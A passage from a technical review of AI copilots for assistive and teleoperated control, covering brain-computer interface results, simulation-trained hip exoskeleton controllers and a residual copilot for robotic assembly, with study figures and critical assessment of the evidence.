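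They first asked participants to move one block to one cross. These were the successful trials:

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In the longer task, participants moved four blocks to four crosses in a prescribed order. The UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's announcement *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that S2 could not do this unaided but finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot. That is an average of about 49 seconds for each of the four pick-ups and four placements.

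The review gives S2's success rate on this task as 93%. This could mean that 26 of 28 blocks ended up on the right cross. It can't be the share of trials that succeeded completely, because there were only seven trials. The rate is much higher than the 10 out of 32 in the table, partly because placing a block anywhere ended a single-block trial, while in the longer task S2 could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

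These results are better evidence of user control than the cursor's hit rate. The fixed rule does not favor any block, so the user's steering has to select one. If each single-block trial required a particular block and cross, choosing both at random would succeed in about one trial in 16, or two in 32, whereas S2 succeeded in ten. Some pairs may have been easier to reach than others, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The study's most striking result, that S2 could do a task only with help, came from a hand-set rule and not from the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

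### When the user wants something else

The arm copilot lets the user choose only among the blocks and crosses. It would not place a block on an empty part of the table, for example. If the arm passed too close to an unwanted block on the way to another, the program could pick up the unwanted one. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users of brain interfaces have preferred more control even where autonomy performed better, so these limits matter for acceptance as well as accuracy.

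Changing the detector's written description could extend it to new objects, but the program would also need a rule for handling each one, because a cup of coffee needs different handling from a block.

The cursor test did not include this problem, because every trial had a target at one of the eight known positions or at the centre. A user who wanted to stop between two targets would have to overcome any pull toward them with the same noisy commands that made assistance necessary. The review suggests environments with unknown targets as a direction for future research.

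In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, Eduardo Fernández, who directs the bioengineering institute at Miguel Hernández University of Elche and did not take part in the study, calls it a preliminary proof of concept. He thinks the approach reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user, but points out that the study had only one patient, no control group, and tasks that did not simulate daily life. Each participant worked both with and without the copilot, so the lack of a control group is less serious than it sounds. But with only one paralysed participant, the study can't show how much the copilot would help other people with paralysis.

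## Hip exoskeletons trained on a simulated body

A hip exoskeleton straps around the waist and thighs and has a motor beside each hip that pushes the thigh forward and back as the wearer walks. It needs to push at the right moment in each stride, because a push that comes a tenth of a second late can make walking harder. Unlike the drone and cursor copilots, it does not need to infer a destination, because the wearer steers.

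Researchers usually judge these devices by metabolic rate, the energy a person uses per second. They calculate it from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the person's breath, then subtract the rate for standing still to get the net metabolic rate.

### Classifiers and torque profiles

A conventional controller first classifies the wearer's activity from its sensor readings, then estimates the gait phase, which is how far the leg has moved through the current stride, from 0% to 100%. For each activity, the designer has stored a torque profile, a curve that gives the motor's turning force at every phase. When someone walks down a corridor and then climbs a flight of stairs, the classifier's output changes from "walking" to "stairs" and the controller changes curves, a mode switch the wearer did not ask for.

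*Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a version with a camera. The program classifies images as uphill, downhill, stairs up or stairs down, and uses a different sine wave for the leg's motion in each category. When the classification is wrong, the wearer gets help meant for different ground. Even when it is right, the transition is awkward.

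Someone also has to tune the curves. In human-in-the-loop optimization, a person walks in the device while a program tries different curves and measures their effect on the body. This can take more than half an hour per person just for walking. *Exo-plore* (2026), a paper on tuning hip assistance in simulation, points out that people with impaired mobility often can't tolerate the procedure, although they may have the most to gain from the device.

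Training on laboratory recordings can also eliminate the need for a classifier. Molinaro and colleagues trained a network on such recordings to estimate the hip moment, the total turning force that the wearer's muscles produce at the joint. Their exoskeleton supplies a fraction of that moment after a short delay, whatever the activity. But the recordings require motion capture and force plates, and the researchers set the delay by hand.

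### Sharing a joint with muscles

The exoskeleton adds its torque to what the muscles produce:

total hip torque = muscle torque + motor torque

The motor's torque adds to the wearer's muscle torque, much as the residual copilot's correction adds to the user's command, but the exoskeleton can't measure the muscle torque. Its sensors register only how the thigh moves under both torques together. The wearer can also push back against the motor, though this takes extra effort.

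Whether the motor helps depends on its power, which is torque times the speed of rotation. If the thigh is swinging forward at 2 radians per second, a forward torque of 10 newton metres (Nm) adds 20 watts. If the motor is still pushing forward when the thigh swings back at 1 radian per second, it removes 10 watts, which the muscles have to replace. A stride at normal walking speed lasts about 1.1 seconds, so there is little time between the forward and backward swings. Yielding therefore means adding little or no torque around the two moments in each stride when the leg changes direction.

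### Three networks and 208 muscles

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, replaced the classifier, the phase estimate and the stored curves with one small network. A motion sensor on each thigh measures the thigh's angle and rotation speed. The network receives the current readings and those from the three previous steps, 16 numbers in all, and determines the motors' torque 100 times a second.

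They trained it on a simulated wearer with 208 muscles and 50 joint motions, which does the job of a surrogate pilot. The force of each muscle is

F = F_max · (a · f_L · f_V + f_P)

where F_max is the muscle's greatest force and a is its activation, from 0 to 1. The factors f_L and f_V depend on the muscle's length and on how fast it is shortening, and f_P is the passive pull of a stretched muscle. A muscle with a maximum of 1,000 newtons, held still at its best length and half activated, pulls with 500 newtons.

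Two of the three networks control this body. The motion imitation network chooses a target angle for every joint, and a standard control rule turns the targets into the joint torques the body needs. Its reward is

0.75 × joint match + 0.5 × pelvis match + 0.2 × balance

The first two terms are highest when the body moves like the person in a recording. Luo and colleagues used ten seconds each of one person walking, running and climbing stairs. The balance term is highest when the pressure under the feet is centred near the middle of the area they cover.

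The muscle coordination network then computes how strongly to activate each muscle. Many combinations of activations give the same joint torque, since muscles on opposite sides of a joint can pull against each other. The network is trained by supervised learning, rather than from a reward, to minimize the difference between desired and actual joint accelerations plus a penalty on leg muscle activation. The penalty makes the simulated muscles relax when an exoskeleton motor takes over part of their work.

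The exoskeleton control network is the only one that runs on the real device. Its reward favours low muscle effort, smooth action and low energy use by the motors. The reward also includes the imitation and balance terms, because without them the network might reduce muscle effort by keeping the wearer from walking. For smoothness, Luo and colleagues penalize the second difference of the output, so a steady rise such as 1, 2, 3 is not penalized but a jump such as 1, 1, 3 is. They chose the reward weights themselves, and found those for the imitation reward by trying every combination from a list.

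The reward uses muscle activation as a substitute for metabolic rate. Luo and colleagues considered simulating metabolic rate directly, but this would have required calibrating hundreds of muscles, and the simulated rate changes too abruptly for reinforcement learning to work well.

The three networks trained together for about eight hours on one graphics card. Domain randomization varied the exoskeleton's mass, centre of mass, friction and sensor delay, as well as the maximum force of the leg muscles to account for stronger and weaker wearers. The straps were modelled as springs and dampers because soft straps do not transmit all of a motor's torque.

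### Eight people per activity

Luo and colleagues tested the controller on a 3.2 kg exoskeleton with a peak torque of 18 Nm. Eight able-bodied people took part in each activity. The table compares their net metabolic rate with assistance and without an exoskeleton.

| Activity | No exoskeleton | With assistance | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.25 m/s | 2.91 W/kg | 2.19 W/kg | 24.3% | 19.9–30.8% |
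| Running, 2.0 m/s | 8.25 W/kg | 7.19 W/kg | 13.1% | 7.6–20.8% |
| Stairs, 65 steps per minute | 5.54 W/kg | 4.66 W/kg | 15.4% | 8.7–25.7% |

Every participant used less energy in every activity when wearing the powered exoskeleton than when not wearing it. This comparison is demanding because the assistance first has to make up for the device's weight. Wearing the device unpowered raised the energy used in walking by 5.4%, so the reduction for walking relative to the unpowered device would be about 28%.

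These results are strong, but they don't show that the learned controller beats a well-tuned conventional one, because Luo and colleagues did not run a conventional controller on the same exoskeleton. They compared their figures with published results from other devices and credited the controller for most of the difference, though a light device with strong motors would also improve the figures.

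The metabolic tests also kept each activity steady for five minutes, and steady activity is the easiest to classify. The evidence on transitions comes from one person, who walked, sped up to a run, slowed down and climbed seven stairs. The torque changed smoothly in shape and size, and on average only 3.47% of the motors' work opposed the leg's motion.

The network learned when to yield to the wearer within a normal stride, but Luo and colleagues set by hand the one switch that turns assistance off completely. If the hip's range of motion differs by more than 50% from the recorded gait, the controller sets the torque to zero and leaves the wearer in full control.

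### A teacher that can feel the muscles

Park, Song and Kang (2026), in *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, also object that the 2024 study neither established that the controller reduced effort in simulation nor compared the real device's torque with the simulated torque. Their own study reports doing both.

They also trained the controller differently, by teacher-to-student distillation. The teacher is a policy that can use everything in the simulator, including muscle forces and the forces under the feet. A real exoskeleton can't measure most of this, so a second network, the student, learns to copy the teacher from a sensor that the device does have. The procedure has four steps:

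1. The teacher learns to walk at 0.7 to 1.5 m/s on slopes of up to 5 degrees, first with the motors off and then with them on.
2. The teacher walks in the simulator while the program records the hip torque it chooses at each moment, along with the thigh's speed of rotation over the previous 0.95 seconds.
3. The student learns to predict the torque from that short history.
4. The student runs on the real exoskeleton.

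The student uses only one axis of one sensor per leg. Park and colleagues chose this axis by comparing a real walker's readings with the simulated ones. The correlation was negative for the other two axes and 0.55 for this one, so even the best signal differed noticeably between the simulator and the device.

The teacher is rewarded mainly for walking at the target speed with little muscle effort and without falling. It does not imitate recorded motion, but its muscle control is still based on human data. Park and colleagues used recordings of people walking to derive muscle synergies, which are groups of muscles that activate together in fixed proportions. The teacher controls ten such groups per leg instead of 40 separate muscles.

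A weakness of this design is that one policy controls both the muscles and the motors, so the simulated wearer and the exoskeleton can coordinate perfectly. A real wearer has to learn what the motors will do, so the simulation probably overestimates the benefit. Even so, average simulated muscle activation fell by only 1.1% on level ground and 3.4% uphill.

Five able-bodied people then walked with the real device. The correlation between the simulated and real torque over a stride averaged 0.82. It was 0.66 downhill, 0.83 on level ground and 0.98 uphill. The torques were also close in size, with a typical gap of 0.03 Nm per kilogram of body weight, or about 2 Nm for a 70 kg person. Park and colleagues describe this as transfer without additional hardware tuning, which is slightly generous, since they used a slower filter on the device and limited how fast the torque could change.

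Nobody specified the timing of the student's torque, which peaked 103 milliseconds after the muscles' torque in one direction and 166 milliseconds after it in the other. Molinaro and colleagues had set delays of 75 to 125 milliseconds by hand. The delay probably helps because a muscle pulls hardest before the leg has picked up speed, and a motor adds more power if it pushes once the leg is moving.

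The study shows that the device delivered roughly the intended torque. It did not measure metabolic rate, so it does not show whether this torque made walking easier.

### Learning in stages

Training a simulated wearer and an exoskeleton together can be unstable because each adapts to the other. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) splits the training into four stages. A simulated wearer with 26 muscles first learns to walk, then to walk with the unpowered device. Next, the wearer's policy stays fixed while the exoskeleton learns when to push, with its torque limited to 6 Nm. In the last stage, both continue to learn, and the torque limit rises to 25 Nm.

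The main part of the exoskeleton's reward in the last stage is

0.3uω − 0.15u²

where u is the motor's torque as a share of its maximum and ω is the hip's speed on a scale from −1 to 1. A further penalty applies when u exceeds 0.8 in either direction. Below that level, the expression is highest when u equals ω. At half speed the best torque is half the maximum, and when the leg stops to change direction the best torque is zero. The reward itself therefore specifies much of the yielding, although other terms, such as one for low hip muscle activation, also affect the result.

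When Yuan and colleagues skipped the third stage, the exoskeleton learned to apply very little torque, peaking at 0.14 of the maximum, compared with 0.83 after the full training. Judging from the formula, this is probably because an untrained policy pushes at random moments, so uω averages out to about zero, while the penalty on u² applies every time. Always yielding would then bring more reward than pushing at the wrong time, and the policy would never discover the right time. When they instead stopped after the third stage, the motors pushed at full strength for most of the stride and reversed abruptly.

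They also had to remove the reward for imitating the recorded hip motion once the exoskeleton started to learn. Otherwise the device could have earned that reward by holding the hip to the recorded path instead of helping the muscles.

Eight healthy adults tested the finished controller on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s, after ten minutes of practice with assistance. With assistance, their net metabolic rate was 19.7% lower than with the device unpowered and 9.1% lower than without an exoskeleton. Wearing the 5.94 kg device unpowered raised the rate by 13.1% compared with walking without it. Because the same people walked in all three conditions, the effect of the assistance can be separated from that of wearing the hardware.

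All eight people used less energy with assistance than without the device, with reductions ranging from about 2% to 19%. Each person's two measurements without the device differed by 6.9% on average, so the smallest reductions could be noise, and the group average is more reliable than the individual results.

The reduction was smaller than in the 2024 study by either comparison. The heavier hardware explains some of the gap in the comparison with no exoskeleton, and the peak torque was also lower, at about 12 Nm. Yuan and colleagues cite two other controllers. One, by Barati and colleagues, was also trained in simulation and achieved a 15.2% reduction relative to no exoskeleton with a 2.9 kg device. The other, which Molinaro and colleagues trained on human recordings, achieved a 12.8% reduction relative to zero torque. The devices and participants differed, so these results don't establish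 which approach is better, but simulation training seems competitive.

### Turning, running and walking backward

An exoskeleton that people will wear while turning or stepping back should be trained with a simulated wearer that can do more than walk forward. *UniExo* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) first trained four expert policies on recordings of walking, turning, running and backward walking. It then distilled them into one policy that controls the 80-muscle simulated wearer, not the exoskeleton. This policy learned to switch between movements through further training on sequences that join them.

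The exoskeleton's network first learned to predict the wearer's hip moment from 0.3 seconds of hip motion, and then trained together with the wearer. Joint training delayed the forward push by about a tenth of a stride in walking and running, and cut the power that opposed the leg's motion by 65% to 81%. The delay fits those that Park and colleagues found.

To prepare the network for real sensors, the researchers stretched and shifted the simulated hip motion in time and changed its size. They also added a small bump in the leg's speed that they had seen in real sensor data, possibly caused by soft tissue moving under the strap. On motion recorded from the participants, a network trained without these variations gave noisy torques that differed from person to person.

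Six people used the device at four treadmill speeds, and about 96% of the motors' work went in the direction of the leg's motion. One participant also walked, turned, ran, stopped and walked backward around a laboratory five times, without activity labels or jumps in the torque. When this person began to run, the torque's rhythm sped up within the first stride.

While the person stood still, the torque was nearly constant and its power was near zero. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success, but any torque delivers almost no power to a leg that isn't moving. A constant torque could still force the wearer to push back, so the torque itself has to be small. To address this, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*, added training examples in which a motionless leg gets zero torque.

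### From simulated savings to measured ones

These studies offer different kinds of evidence, which can show that a controller reduces effort in the simulator, delivers the intended torque on a real device, or measurably helps the wearer. In *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations*, also included in the table, You and Zhou (2026) trained hip and knee controllers and checked them against recordings of nine people.

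| Study | Benefit in simulation | Torque on a real device | Measured benefit to wearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Not reported | Smooth across activities; not compared with simulation | 24.3%, 13.1% and 15.4% relative to no exoskeleton; 8 people per activity |
| Park and colleagues | Up to 3.4% less muscle activation | Correlation of 0.82 with simulation; 5 people | Not measured |
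| Yuan and colleagues, staged training | 6.1% less muscle activation than with the device unpowered | 98% of power in the direction of motion; 8 people | 19.7% relative to unpowered, 9.1% relative to no exoskeleton; 8 people |
| Yuan and colleagues, UniExo | More of the motors' work helps the leg; no muscle savings reported | 96% of work in the direction of motion; 6 people | Not measured |
| Choi and colleagues | 1.5% lower metabolic rate with hip assistance in healthy walking | Close match with simulation; 3 people | 6.9% relative to unpowered; 3 people |
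| You and Zhou | Lower joint moments | Not tested | Not measured |

A good result in one column is weak evidence of a good result in the next. In the staged-training study, muscle activation fell by 6.1% in the simulator, while real wearers' metabolic rate fell by 19.7%, both relative to the unpowered device. As Liu and colleagues caution, average activation and energy use are different quantities, so the two numbers need not agree. A designer therefore can't infer the size of the real benefit from the simulation, and a device that saves 1% or 2% in the simulator may or may not be useful in practice.

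Closely matching the simulated torque also doesn't guarantee a net benefit to the wearer. Choi and colleagues reproduced their simulated torque very closely at normal walking speed, after raising the motors' output by half to make up for losses in the straps. The three men who tested the device used an average of 6.9% less metabolic energy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. All three improved, but the researchers did no statistical test. They also did not measure walking without the device, so the energy saved might not make up for the energy spent carrying its 4 kg.

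You and Zhou compared their networks' torques with joint moments recorded from people wearing an unpowered exoskeleton, who could not react to the assistance. The correlation at the hip reached 0.98 on a gentle downhill slope, but the agreement was worse at the knee and on steeper ground. You and Zhou also trained separate networks for level ground and for each slope, and the level-ground network underestimated the torque on ramps. A device that used these networks would again need a way to choose between them.

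### People with impaired gait

None of these studies tested a simulation-trained controller on a person with a gait impairment. Luo and colleagues say their controller is not directly applicable to people with impaired gaits, because they move too differently from able-bodied people. The rule that turns off the torque for unusual gaits could also leave some of them without any help.

The simulations have covered more than the human tests. *Robust Walking Control of a Lower Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2023) describes an earlier controller by some of the same researchers, trained with a simulated wearer who had quadriplegia and did not move voluntarily. The wearer therefore had no share in the control, whereas most people who could use a hip exoskeleton can still move their legs to some extent.

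Choi and colleagues instead weakened one group of muscles on one side of the body to 5% of its normal strength. They trained a controller for an ankle exoskeleton on a wearer with weak calf muscles, and another for a hip exoskeleton on a wearer with weak hip flexors, the muscles that lift the thigh. The reward favored a healthy gait at a low metabolic cost and did not specify which leg to help. Both controllers learned to assist the two legs differently, targeting the weak side. The difference in joint angles between the legs fell from 6.0 to 3.7 degrees with the ankle device and from 7.4 to 3.6 degrees with the hip device. Depending on walking speed, the simulated metabolic cost fell by 2.0% to 10.5% with the ankle device and by 8.4% to 13.4% with the hip device.

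They prefer to reward low metabolic energy use because a reward for positive hip power, as in staged training, largely prescribes the pattern of assistance. Rewarding positive power would also suit the knee badly, since the knee mostly absorbs energy in walking. But their reward is still based on the assumption that the wearer should walk like a healthy person, which may be the wrong target for someone who has adapted to a permanent weakness. The model also leaves out the changes in coordination and muscle stiffness that a stroke can cause in addition to weakness.

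Exoskeletons with other kinds of controller have improved walking after a stroke, so such users may also benefit from controllers trained in simulation, despite the lack of tests. They would also have to do much less in a trial of a finished controller than in hours of tuning. In the test by Choi and colleagues, the metabolic measurements required four six-minute walks, with a rest before each.

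## An assembly copilot built from five minutes of recordings

Schaff and Walter tested their residual copilot, which adds a learned correction to the user's command, only in simulation. In March 2026, Sha, Wang and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Pennsylvania applied the same idea to a real robot arm that assembles small parts. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, they also replaced the cloned pilots with a simpler surrogate.

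The person moves a "teacher arm" by hand, and the robot mirrors it. The three tasks come from a standard assembly test board, and the parts fit together with less than a millimetre to spare:

- Gear meshing: pick up a gear, push it onto its shaft and mesh it with the gears beside it.
- Peg insertion: pick up an 8 mm peg and push it to the bottom of its hole.
- Nut threading: pick up a large nut (size M32) and tighten it by at least half a turn. The teacher arm can't turn that far at once, so this takes three turns of 60 degrees.

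An attempt fails if the person drops the part or the contact force exceeds the arm's safety limit. Such tasks are hard to do remotely because people see the parts from a limited angle, the robot responds with a delay, and a gripper doesn't move like a hand.

The method has five steps:

1. Record less than five minutes of a person doing the task with the real arm.
2. Build a surrogate pilot from these recordings.
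3. Tune the simulator until the simulated arm moves like the recorded one.
4. Train the copilot with the surrogate pilot in the simulator.
5. Run the copilot on the real arm, with real people and no further training.

### A pilot that looks up its commands

The surrogate is a nearest-neighbour model, which means that it stores the recordings and looks up the moments most like the present one. Each recorded command consists of a target position p for the gripper, a target orientation q and a gripper opening w. The distance between two commands is

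d = c₁ · ‖p − p′‖ + c₂ · (angle between q and q′) + c₃ · |w − w′|

Sha and colleagues chose the three weights that best predicted the recorded commands from their neighbours. While the simulation runs, the program finds the k nearest commands and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(−d/T), where d is the command's distance and T is a constant called the temperature. If three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 and T is 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

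The program then replays 5 to 15 consecutive commands from that point in the recording, which would take the real arm from a third of a second to one second. If it looked up a new command at every step, it could keep switching between two recordings and complete neither movement.

It also adds random noise to the commands, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. At each step, the new gate value is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times a coin flip (0 or 1). Three ones in a row raise the gate from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.49, so the noise grows and fades gradually, a little like the errors of a person who loses their aim for a moment and recovers.

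The recordings can include failed attempts, because the surrogate only has to behave like a person, not do the task well. But the distance formula has no term for contact forces or the positions of the parts, so the surrogate responds only to where the gripper is. A person would also back off after feeling or seeing a gear jam.

### Retrieval and cloning

A cloned pilot trained on a few minutes of recordings works reasonably well near the states in those recordings. Elsewhere it has to extrapolate, and one poor command can lead to a state where its next command is worse. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) lists such compounding errors as one reason policies trained on few demonstrations end up in unfamiliar states.

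A copilot in training makes this worse, because its early corrections are more or less random. Suppose the recordings all stay within 2 cm of a path to the peg, and the copilot pushes the gripper 5 cm to one side. A cloned network has no training examples there and could output almost anything. The nearest-neighbour pilot still returns a command that a person gave in the recordings. Since each command is a target position, not a speed, following it should also bring the gripper back toward the recorded path.

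This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with cloning is less clear than it sounds. The cloned pilot in this study was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, then moved the cup, added distracting objects and showed it pictures of a cat and a dog. Each time, the policy reproduced one of its training sequences almost exactly. A diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations may therefore also work by looking up recorded actions. The cloned pilot may have generalized more, because it received measured positions instead of images and Sha and colleagues expanded its recordings to 2,000 by shifting and rotating them, typically by about 2 cm and 5 degrees.

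If both pilots retrieve recorded actions, the noise built into the nearest-neighbour pilot could explain part of the difference. The comparison does not separate the effect of noise from that of retrieval. In the 2020 lander game, the copilot trained with a noisy pilot did better than the other copilots with most pilots.

### Matching the simulator to the arm

To keep contact gentle, the arm yields when it touches something, as if a spring and a damper connected the gripper to its target position:

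f = M · acceleration + D · velocity + K · (position − target)

Here f is the contact force, M is a virtual mass, D is the damping and K is the stiffness. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the gripper 1 cm away from its target.

Sha and colleagues tuned these values in the simulator, along with the joint controllers' gains, the friction and the parts' centres of mass, until the simulated movements matched the recordings. The final stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre on the real arm but only 200 in the simulator, where the same push would move the gripper 5 cm. For rotation, the simulated arm is ten times stiffer than the real one. The real arm also has zero damping and relies on its built-in controller for stability. The two arms use different controllers, so their settings don't have to agree, but even when their movements match well, their contact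 forces may not.

For domain randomization, they then varied the following:

| Quantity | Variation in training |
|---|---|
| Stiffness and virtual mass | 95% to 105% of the tuned values |
| Measured positions of the parts | Random error, standard deviation 2 mm |
| Starting position | Standard deviation 2 cm |
| Starting orientation | Standard deviation 2 degrees |
| Length of the replayed recording | 5 to 15 commands |
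| Noise in the surrogate's commands | −0.6 to 0.6 in each dimension, times the gate |

The controller varies by only 5% in either direction, so the copilot depends heavily on the tuning. The position error is typically 2 mm, but the clearance is less than 1 mm, so the copilot can't insert a peg just by aiming at the measured position of the hole. It has to use information from contact, although it receives no force readings. It could detect contact when the gripper stops following its commands, and its network has a memory that would help.

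### The correction and the reward

The arm carries out

a = u ⊕ αδ

where u is the person's command and δ is the residual action. The residual scale α converts the network's output into physical distances and angles, and has nothing to do with the tolerance α of the 2018 copilot. If full output meant 1 cm and the person aimed 3 mm to the right of the hole, an output of 0.3 to the left would put the target in the centre. Sha and colleagues do not give the value of α, although it largely determines how much authority the copilot has.

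The operator ⊕ adds positions and gripper openings as usual and applies rotations one after the other. Rotations need their own rule because the result of turning a part about two different axes depends on the order.

The network receives 35 numbers describing the gripper's position, orientation, opening and speed, its position relative to the held part and the fixed part, the person's command, and the network's own previous correction. The copilot has little to infer beyond when and how the person wants to proceed, because the input already identifies which part goes where and the reward for success is specific to the task. Formally, though, the person's goal is still hidden, as it was for the drone copilots.

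At each step, the reward is the sum of these terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correction size | −‖δ‖ | 0.1 |
| Tilt | Minus the gripper's angle from upright | 1.0 |
| Contact force | Minus a capped penalty that depends on the force | 0.2 |
| Alignment | 1 if the held part is close to the assembly axis | 0.05 |
| Smoothness | Minus the change in δ since the last step | 0.1 |
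| Failure | −1 for dropping the part or running out of time | 50 |
| Success | 1, the first time the task succeeds | 30 |

All except the last belong to the general reward. The success term is the task reward, and for the gear and the peg it requires the part to be within 2.5 mm of its final position. The nut also has to turn by 180 degrees. In the 2020 method, the program adjusted the balance between safety and small corrections during training. Here the weights are fixed, and the penalty for failure is larger than the reward for success.

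Training uses proximal policy optimization, as in the 2020 method, and runs 128 simulated arms at once. When the real arm is in use, a camera and an existing vision model estimate the positions of the parts 15 times a second. The program converts the pose of the teacher arm into a target for the gripper, adds the correction, and calculates the joint angles for the corrected target.

### Sixteen people assemble parts

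Sixteen male students aged 20 to 30 took part. Twelve novices, who had controlled a robot this way fewer than 20 times, did either gear meshing or peg insertion. The other four, who had done so at least 50 times, did nut threading. After a five-minute warm-up, participants alternated between working alone and with the copilot. They made ten attempts per condition with the gear, eight with the peg and five with the nut.

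Sha and colleagues report higher success rates with the copilot on all three tasks, generally shorter completion times, and lower workload ratings. In nut threading, success improved by up to 30%. For each task, their project page also compares the same person's results with and without the copilot. Success with the nut rose from 40% to 100%, the average time for the gear fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds, and the time for the peg fell from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds. With five attempts per condition, those success rates would be two and five successes, so the nut result is presumably one participant's, not the whole group's.

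With the nut, the copilot kept the gripper upright and amplified the person's turns, because people working alone often lost alignment or turned too little. With the gear, it completed the insertion and made small rotations to fit the teeth together. With the peg, it held the gripper centred above the part but let the person decide when to close it.

Some of this resembles the older designs in which a program takes over near the goal. Participants were told in their instructions that the copilot would complete an insertion once the arm was close. But the copilot learned the distance at which this happens, rather than having a person choose it.

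Sha and colleagues conclude that the copilot improves success for novices and speed for experienced operators. But the two groups did different tasks, so this difference could come from the task rather than from experience. The result for nut threading is also less certain than the others because it comes from only four people and 20 attempts per condition.

Participants knew which condition they were in, so expectations may have affected their ratings. The robot also followed the teacher arm's joint angles directly without the copilot, but a gripper target with it. A placebo copilot like the one in the 2020 study would have removed this difference.

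A second comparison, in gear meshing, better isolates the effect of the surrogate pilot. Novices used two residual copilots that were identical except that one was trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot and the other with the cloned pilot. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the nearest-neighbour version, and they rated it as following their intent more closely.

### Diffusion copilots

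Sha and colleagues also compared their method with copilots that learn from demonstrations, including diffusion models. To train a diffusion model, the program adds random noise to expert actions, and the network learns to predict that noise. The trained network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has an action that an expert might take in the current state.

An action produced in this way would ignore the user, so Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, start from the user's command and add only some of the noise. After k steps of added noise, the command u has become

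√ā · u + √(1 − ā) · ε

where ε is random noise and ā falls from 1 toward 0 as k increases. If u is 0.5 and ā is 0.64, the result is 0.4 + 0.6ε, which still carries some of the user's direction. The network then removes the noise, which moves the command toward actions that experts take.

The share of the full noising process that the program uses works much like the blending weight. At 0 the command passes through unchanged, and at 1 none of it remains. Unlike policy blending, the method does not average two commands. If experts pass an obstacle on either side, a user who steers slightly left will probably end up with an expert's left turn. In a simple test with two goals, where the pilot always wanted the left one, most runs reached the left goal under moderate noise, but under full noise they split evenly between the two.

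This copilot needs good demonstrations but no surrogate pilot or reward of its own. Yoneda and colleagues collected the demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning with a reward, keeping only the successful runs. They used ten million steps for the lander game, in which 17 people succeeded on 32% of flights with the copilot and 2% without it. Another 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. With the copilot, their success rate rose from 89% to 100% and the average attempt became about a third shorter.

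The copilot can also hinder a user who needs no help. In a simulated task of pushing a block to one of two zones, it reduced an expert's success rate from 99% to 94.67%.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DexterityGen*, built a diffusion copilot for a robot hand with 16 joints, using a different way to include the user. Their model starts from pure noise, and after each step of noise removal the program also moves the result toward the user's command:

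new motion = motion − strength · gradient of ‖motion − command‖²

Suppose one fingertip's motion is currently 0.2 and the command is 0.8. The gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −1.2, so a strength of 0.1 raises the motion to 0.32. The actual formula also scales this shift by the amount of noise left at that step. If the strength is too low, the hand holds the object safely but doesn't move it where the user wants, and if it is too high, the hand carries out dangerous commands.

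The training data came from simulated hands trained by reinforcement learning to move objects from one grasp to another. It contained ten billion steps, or 31.7 years of experience. In tests with a real hand, two users never managed to turn an object to a given orientation without the copilot, but succeeded in 9 to 13 of 20 attempts with it, depending on the object's size and the palm's direction. Tool use was harder, and users turned a screwdriver successfully in only 3 of 20 attempts.

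When a user mistakenly lifted a finger that supported the object, this copilot kept the finger in place. The same behaviour makes it hard to put the object down on purpose, and Yin and colleagues found that the practical solution was to switch the copilot off. So this design still has a mode switch that the copilot did not learn.

### Every copilot with every pilot

Sha and colleagues tested four copilots in simulation. Two were residual copilots, one trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot and the other with the cloned pilot. The other two were diffusion copilots that used the same kind of guidance as DexterityGen. One learned from the human recordings, and the other from 2,000 successful runs per task by the main residual copilot paired with its surrogate.

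They also trained an "expert" pilot on those successful runs, then made laggy and noisy versions of it. The laggy pilot repeated its last command 80% of the time. Each cell in the table below gives the scores for gear meshing, peg insertion and nut threading, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Test pilot | No copilot | Diffusion copilot, expert data | Diffusion copilot, human recordings | Residual copilot, trained with cloned pilot | Residual copilot, trained with nearest-neighbour pilot |
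|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.65 |
| Noisy | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.92 / 0.69 |
| Expert | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.53 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.74 |
| Cloned | 0.84 / 0.71 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.89 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.01 | 0.70 / 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.83 / 0.21 |
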